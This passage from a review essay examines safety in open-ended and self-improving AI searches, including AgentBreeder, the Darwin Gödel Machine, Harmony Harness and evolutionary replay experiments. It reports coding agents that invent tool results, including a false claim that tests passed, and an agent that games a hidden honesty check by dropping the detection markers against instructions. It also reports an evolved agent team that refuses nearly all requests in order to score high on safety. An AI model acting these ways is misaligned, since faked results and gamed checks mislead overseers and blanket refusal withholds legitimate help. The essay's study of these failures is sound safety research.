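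This kind of filter would need changing before it could keep a search away from danger. Suppose the 15 interesting tasks each have a weight of 1, and the model marks 90 others, which reduces their weights from 1 to 0.001 each. The marked tasks still have a combined weight of 0.09 against 15, so the agent will attempt one of them in about six of every 1,000 draws. That hardly matters if the marked tasks are boring, but it could matter a great deal if they are dangerous.

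*OMNI-EPIC* filters more strictly, discarding any new task that fails its check for interestingness. In tests with a simulated robot, the system kept generating new tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the robot had learned.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley et al., 2023) applied the idea to creative writing. A language model wrote variations on stories, poems and opinion pieces, judged their quality, and sorted them into niches by features such as tone or genre. The search kept the best text in each niche. It filled more niches with good texts than methods that did not search for diversity, and human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements.

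None of these selection steps is designed to filter out harmful tasks. OMNI's prompt specifies skills that are interestingly different, and OMNI-EPIC checks whether tasks are new, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. A dangerous task can meet all of these criteria. For example, one of the random tasks generated for comparison in OMNI tells a simulated kitchen robot to put a knife in the microwave. This causes no damage in simulation, and an agent that has never done it could learn something new from it. A language model may refuse to propose an obviously dangerous task, but a designer who wants that protection has to request it and test whether it works.

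OMNI-EPIC is a natural place to add safety conditions because it writes both the simulated world and the reward for each task. One of its examples rewards a robot for getting through an obstacle course quickly without touching red objects. A designer could require a similar condition in every task. The agents would then learn to avoid the harms named in the condition, but not necessarily other harms.

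### Breeding teams of agents for safety

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, put a safety score into the search itself. Their system evolves scaffolds, which are programs that organise several copies of a language model into a team. One team might have its members debate an answer, for example, while another has each member play a different expert. The search starts with seven teams designed by people and repeats these steps:

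- It scores each new team on one test of capability and one of safety.
- It groups teams with similar names and code into clusters, which serve as niches.
- In each cluster it finds the Pareto front, meaning the teams that no other team in the cluster beats on one score without doing worse on the other.
- A language model alters teams from these fronts or combines two of them, producing ten new teams per generation.

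Rosser and Foerster ran the search for 20 generations on each of three capability tests: DROP, which tests reading comprehension, MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. For safety, the teams answered harmful requests from a collection called SaladData, and a language model judged the answers against a list of principles. A separate test of helpfulness, which did not drive the search, used questions from TruthfulQA. The best starting team for safety scored 40.8%, and all seven scored between 85% and 87% for helpfulness. These are the teams that Rosser and Foerster chose as the best overall from each run:

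| Run | Best starting capability | Chosen team's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average relative safety uplift of 79.4%. The average gain over the safest starting team was 32.4 percentage points, nearly all of it from the first two runs.

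They also say capability stayed the same or improved. That fits the MMLU and GPQA runs, where the small gains are within the margin of error. But the team chosen from the DROP run scored 16 points below the best starting team. Another team from that run scored 79.0 on DROP but only 46.4 on safety, so the run produced no team that was very good at both. The team chosen from the MMLU run lost about ten points of helpfulness.

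The highest safety score, 95.2%, came from a team in the GPQA run that tended to refuse. It answered science questions about as well as the starting teams, but it gave a stock apology in response to other questions, and its helpfulness was only 49.6%. Its refusals scored well on the safety test because refusing is a perfect answer to a harmful request. The capability test did not detect the problem because it contained only science questions.

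Rosser and Foerster noticed this and excluded such teams when they picked the best ones. Otherwise, they chose teams by adding the capability and safety scores. On the final test scores, the refusing team's total was 126.4 and the chosen team's was 86.0, so this rule alone would have favoured the refusing team. Adding helpfulness as a third score would not have changed the order, since the totals would have been 176.0 and 172.8. Excluding the refusing team therefore required a person to judge that a team which refuses so much is not a good one.

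The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. One starting team, whose members play different roles, gave safe answers 18.0% of the time in the main experiment. In a second experiment with the same collection of questions, its score works out to 53.6% safe answers. The reported margins of error are only about six points, so something besides the sampling error they cover must have differed between the experiments. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites the 79.4% uplift as evidence that scaffold design strongly affects safety. That is plausible, but the exact figure comes from only three runs, one for each capability test.

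The second experiment reversed the safety score, so that the search rewarded unsafe answers. After ten generations, the most unsafe team gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting team. Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe teams are easier to find than safe ones. The evidence is weak, because the margins of error overlap and most of the starting teams were already unsafe. But the experiment does show that reversing the score is enough to turn a search for safer agents into a search for more harmful ones.

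### Selecting against invented tool results

Zhang and colleagues, who built the DGM, tried selecting for a narrower kind of honesty. When a coding agent's log became very long, its language model sometimes wrote a tool's input and output as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

The team ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new score in place of the usual coding score. Each agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it earned up to one point for not making up tool calls and, only if it had made up none, up to one more for using real tools throughout. The highest possible average was 2. To detect made-up calls, the researchers had the agent's program insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

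One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Earlier versions of it had improved the record of tool use, and later versions compared the model's text with that record and removed results that no tool had produced. This made the output more reliable, although the language model never changed and could still invent results.

Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It still invented tool calls, but the check could not detect them because the agent had stopped inserting the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. If the researchers had used the top scorer, they would have replaced a partial solution with one that only appeared to work.

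### Do hidden or fixed evaluators solve the problem?

In both experiments, a safety score inside the loop became one more target for the search. This can happen without any agent intending to cheat, because a search keeps the variants that score well, whatever the reason. An AgentBreeder run produces 200 new teams, so even a small flaw in the safety test has many chances to raise some team's score, and selection then favours that team as a parent.

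The DGM experiment partly supports the reply that designers should hide the evaluator or put it where agents cannot change it. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from agents during self-modification, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could read it. But the agent with the perfect score got around a hidden check. It could not reach the checking code, but it could edit the program that produced the markers the code relied on. A log of tool calls kept outside the agent's program would have closed this gap.

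*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system with stronger separation. A harness is the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and checks. The agent may rewrite its harness, but all the safeguards are in parts it cannot modify. The system also scans records of test runs for signs of reward hacking, and the paper recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

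Separating the evaluator from the system it scores prevents tampering, but it does not fix a test that rewards the wrong thing. AgentBreeder's refusing team did not need to read or alter the evaluator to give the answers that earned the most points. Those answers would have received the same safety scores if the scoring code had been hidden.

A better remedy for refusal is to test safety and usefulness on the same task. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that write code. Each program must pass ordinary tests and resist a real attack that the agent cannot see while it works. An empty program may be secure, but it fails the ordinary tests. The goal is narrower than AgentBreeder's because it concerns whether the code is secure, not how the agent behaves.

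Their search keeps several harnesses, each the best found so far for a different balance between working code and security. It compares harnesses by their largest weighted shortfall:

g(H) = max λⱼ (zⱼ − fⱼ(H))

Here fⱼ(H) is harness H's score on goal j, zⱼ is the best score seen on that goal, and λⱼ is the goal's weight. A lower g is better. Suppose one harness scores 90 for working code and 60 for security, another scores 75 on both, and the best score seen on each goal is 100. Both harnesses average 75, but under g a high score on one goal does not offset a low score on the other. With equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 20 for the first harness and 12.5 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher.

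On the 30 SecRepoBench tasks that guided the search, security rose from 56.7% to 93.3%, and the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 46.7% to 76.7%. A version with a hard minimum for safety reached only 60.0% for security, because once a harness passed the minimum, nothing in the search favoured making it safer. Similarly, a minimal criterion for safety in an open-ended search would exclude the worst artefacts without encouraging safer ones.

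Yu and colleagues also tested each method on tasks that were not used in the search and involved unfamiliar kinds of failure. A DGM-style search that combined both goals into one score had gained 20 points of security on the search tasks but kept none of that gain on the new ones. Harmony Harness kept 20.0 of its 36.6 points. On a second benchmark, the DGM-style search kept about a third of its gain and Harmony Harness kept half. The exact shares are uncertain because each set had only about 30 tasks, but every method looked safer on the tasks that had guided it than on the unfamiliar ones. Developers who report only the score used for selection will therefore tend to overstate how safe their system is.

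*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposed adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass before it can modify the next one, although its own initial benchmarks measured capability. In *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), the tests evolve too. The system first evolves safety harnesses and rejects any apparent safety gain that comes from failing to complete tasks, which rules out AgentBreeder's refusing team. It then evolves new attacks against the strongest harnesses, checks that the attacks leave the original tasks intact, and uses them to guide another round of evolution.

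Evolving the attacks makes it harder for a harness to succeed by fitting one fixed test. But once the new attacks guide the search, they become targets too, and harnesses may end up resisting only the kinds of attack this process tends to produce. Developers still need some tests that play no part in selecting harnesses, and they need to replace any they start using to choose between versions.

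## What became of the proposed measurements and benchmarks?

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed five main measurements and benchmarks in 2020, and the forking experiment has the clearest successors. Researchers have since often restarted evolutionary searches from saved states, but nearly always to explain evolution or improve a search, not to make one safe. The record for the other four proposals is incomplete because it comes from studies of related questions, not from a search for each proposal's successors, so it may have missed some.

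### Replaying evolution from a saved point

The proposal to copy a search partway through and compare the copies drew on work with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs like those in Tierra. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami reported that such organisms adapted quickly to a new environment, but that their history still affected how well they did, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

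Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, varied how long programs evolved before entering a new world. They let ten populations evolve from one ancestor and took the most common program from each after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 time steps. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten new populations in each of two new worlds, making 600 in all. One world rewarded the 38 logic functions that had been rewarded before, along with 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones. Within the same world, differences between populations with the same founder could come only from chance, while differences between the groups descended from different founders reflected the founders' histories.

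In the world that rewarded only new functions, adaptation mattered more than history, even for the populations with the longest history. In the overlapping world, the two mattered equally to the fitness of those populations. Program length, which selection hardly affected, depended mostly on history and chance in both worlds.

The result about length has implications for safety, although Bundy and colleagues were not studying safety. Earlier experiments with microbes and digital organisms had also shown that evolution tends to repeat itself in the traits it strongly selects for and varies more in the rest. The maze-solving rescue robots are not rewarded or penalized for how they treat people, so that may be one of the traits that vary. In that case, even if every copy of the search produced equally skilled robots, the designer would not know how the next copy's robots would behave around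 people. Harmful traits that help a robot score should be more predictable, because many copies would produce them.

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, replayed a search in much finer steps. They evolved 1,000 populations of small programs that had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three found a perfect solution within 200 generations. For each of these, Ferguson and Lalejini went back to every generation before the solution appeared, ran 100 new continuations from it, and counted how many succeeded.

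In one population, the share of successful continuations jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39. The best score did not change, and the solution was still 36 generations away. In another, the share jumped from 5% to 62% while the best score rose by one percentage point. If the outcome had been a dangerous ability instead of a correct program, an overseer who watched only the best score would have had no warning in the first case and almost none in the second.

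However, replays would be a poor way to detect danger early. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that they take longer than letting the original run finish and reveal little until at least one run has produced the outcome. A replay also has to produce a dangerous ability in order to reveal it. If no replay produces the ability, that is only weak reassurance, since an outcome with a 3% chance of occurring in each replay would fail to appear in 100 replays about 5% of the time.

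Replays are better suited to finding out afterwards which changes mattered. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) used them to study how digital organisms evolve associative learning. In one case, a single mutation that lowered fitness raised the chance of evolving this ability by 64 percentage points. They had measured the value of a stepping stone, which came 26 steps before the mutation that completed the ability. Researchers could use the same method to measure how much a safety rule hinders a search, by replaying the search from the same point with and without the rule.

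Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, provide a hint of a cheaper warning. They study simulated worlds in which moving matter forms lifelike patterns, and they measure how differently the parts of a world are about to change. If a share p of the parts follows one law of motion, L₁, and the rest follow another, L₂, the measure is

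H = 2p(1 − p) × D(L₁, L₂)

where D is the distance between the two laws. H is zero when all the parts follow the same law and highest when the two groups are equal in size. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues restarted worlds from exactly the same state with different random events, and found that states with a higher H led to futures that lay further apart. A similar measure for agents might tell an overseer when copies of a search are about to diverge. But these worlds contain no agents that pursue goals, and futures can differ widely without any of them being dangerous.

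### Repeating searches driven by language models

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how much a language model explores when it repeatedly alters a program. The model made 300 changes in a row to a small program, and the researchers accepted every valid one, so that no selection took place. They ran 30 such chains for each of four instructions. The average chain contained:

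| Instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Ordinary random mutation produced about 270 programs and 143 structures. Chains with the same instruction gave similar counts, so a designer could learn from a few trials how widely the model explores under a given instruction. Reading the instruction is a poor substitute, because in a wider test of 50 instructions, some with similar meanings gave very different results. The counts do not show whether separate chains reached the same programs, which a forking experiment would measure.

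Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, did compare where separate runs ended up. A language model wrote programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War, and in the full version each new champion had to beat all the earlier ones. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the champions came to behave more alike, judged by their results against 317 human-written programs, but their code remained as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

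This suggests that what an overseer learns about behaviour in one run may apply to another, even if the code looks quite different. But Kumar and colleagues measured how well the programs fight, which is what the search rewarded. Judging by the experiments on digital organisms, runs would probably agree less in anything the search did not reward.

Zhang and colleagues, the team that studied out-of-date scores in the DGM's archive, came closest to running a forking experiment about safety. They cite the 2020 paper for its points about preserving constraints as a system changes, not for forking, but they repeatedly continued a search from a shared starting point under different rules. In one comparison, they started from 42 programs that had failed on safety and had a language model edit either the failed program or the safe original. Editing the original restored safety more often, though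 the size of the difference depended on the model.

Their experiments also give some evidence that failures are repeatable. After the permission rules changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail at work they were allowed to do, and those from Qwen3 Coder remained correct. On these tasks, the type of failure depended more on the model than on chance, so an overseer could have predicted it from earlier runs with the same model.

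### Steering a search and testing what it makes

Ecoffet and colleagues also wanted to train a controller that would take a precisely stated goal and choose incentives to lead an open-ended search to it. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues, who had a different purpose, used a simpler method, choosing the settings of their simulated worlds with a formula for complexity. These settings scored higher than random ones in three kinds of world. This shows that someone can steer a simple world towards one general property, but the method does not produce a controller that could choose incentives for a new goal.

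Kumar and colleagues found a single setting with a clear effect. Champions sometimes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When each new program had to beat up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest, the number of cycles fell by 77%. A controller would have to learn many such effects, and the experiment with 50 instructions suggests that this would take many trials. None of these studies tried to steer a search towards cooperative or harmless agents.

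The evidence on what became of selective discovery, the benchmark with forbidden niches, is indirect. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues still listed constrained exploration as a direction for future research. They suggested borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning, such as statistical models that help reject candidates likely to be unsafe, and adding safety constraints to minimal criterion coevolution. They also called for benchmarks tailored to open-ended AI, with tasks and criteria that change along with the system, because existing benchmarks do not capture such change. Their call suggests that no widely used benchmark had filled the gap, although they could have missed a small one.

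Kumar and colleagues tried judging artefacts before running them, as strict selective discovery requires, but they predicted performance in simulated battles rather than danger. From a program's code alone, a simple statistical model predicted what share of the human-written programs that program would beat or tie with, and accounted for 46% of the variation. They suggest using such predictions to discard weak programs without simulating their battles. Filtering out dangerous programs would require far more accuracy than filtering out weak ones, which can save time even with many mistakes.

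Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed training agents in one simulator and testing them in a more accurate one, and two studies did something somewhat similar. Bundy and colleagues moved evolved programs into a second world, though that world was no more realistic than the first. Zhang and colleagues came closer, because their change in the permission rules introduced something absent during the first round of optimisation, much as real environments contain things a simulator leaves out. But neither study used a robot or a second physics engine, so they provide little evidence about whether POET's walkers would stay upright in a more accurate simulator.

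In 2024, Hughes and colleagues still hoped for automatic interpretability, and Sheth and colleagues list automating interpretability research as an opportunity for open-ended AI. Many systems no longer invent the unfamiliar neural networks that it was meant to explain. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or the raw weights of neural networks, while many newer ones change the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a language model. People can read most of these changes, which removes part of the problem, but they still cannot tell from a prompt what the model will do with it, as the 50 instructions showed.

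### Why were the measurements neglected?

Researchers took up Lehman's 2019 idea of using diversity-seeking search to find failures in other AI systems, and they now apply it to language models. Some other early proposals fared differently. Part of the reason may be that Lehman's idea gives developers a list of faults to fix, which they would not get directly from measuring how far copies of a search diverge. This explanation is an inference.

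Ren and colleagues and Sheth and colleagues both describe the field's move to language models. This move may have led researchers to drop the proposals, but that is an inference, and it fits some proposals better than others. The selective discovery benchmark used evolved images and the simulator test used POET, so both would have needed redesigning. The inference fits the forking experiment less well, because that experiment needs only a search whose state can be saved, and Zhang and colleagues' work shows that this is possible with language models too.

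Cost is another likely reason. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving coding agent, says the expense of such experiments limited how many independent runs it could report. A full run of the DGM on SWE-bench costs about $22,000, so 100 continuations from the halfway point would cost roughly $1.1 million. A sandbox is probably much cheaper and protects every run, though none of these papers compares the two costs.

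The computation required is much less of an obstacle in small systems. Ferguson and Lalejini ran about 37,000 replays just to demonstrate their method. Artificial-life laboratories, where Ecoffet and colleagues wanted the work to begin, could therefore have used replays to study safety.

A shortage of people who work on both subjects fits this evidence better. Sheth and colleagues call research that combines safety and open-endedness "under-explored" and ask the two communities to collaborate. Evolution researchers had the methods and software for replays but used them to study evolution. No source shows that the shortage caused the neglect, so this too is an inference.

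Some safety researchers may also have seen no need for a separate line of work. Rohin Shah argued in the Alignment Newsletter that deep reinforcement learning raises much the same problems. Researchers who agreed could have studied safe exploration or interpretability in that field without mentioning open-ended search. This explains less about the learned controller, because the controller would help answer the question Shah liked most, which was about environments.
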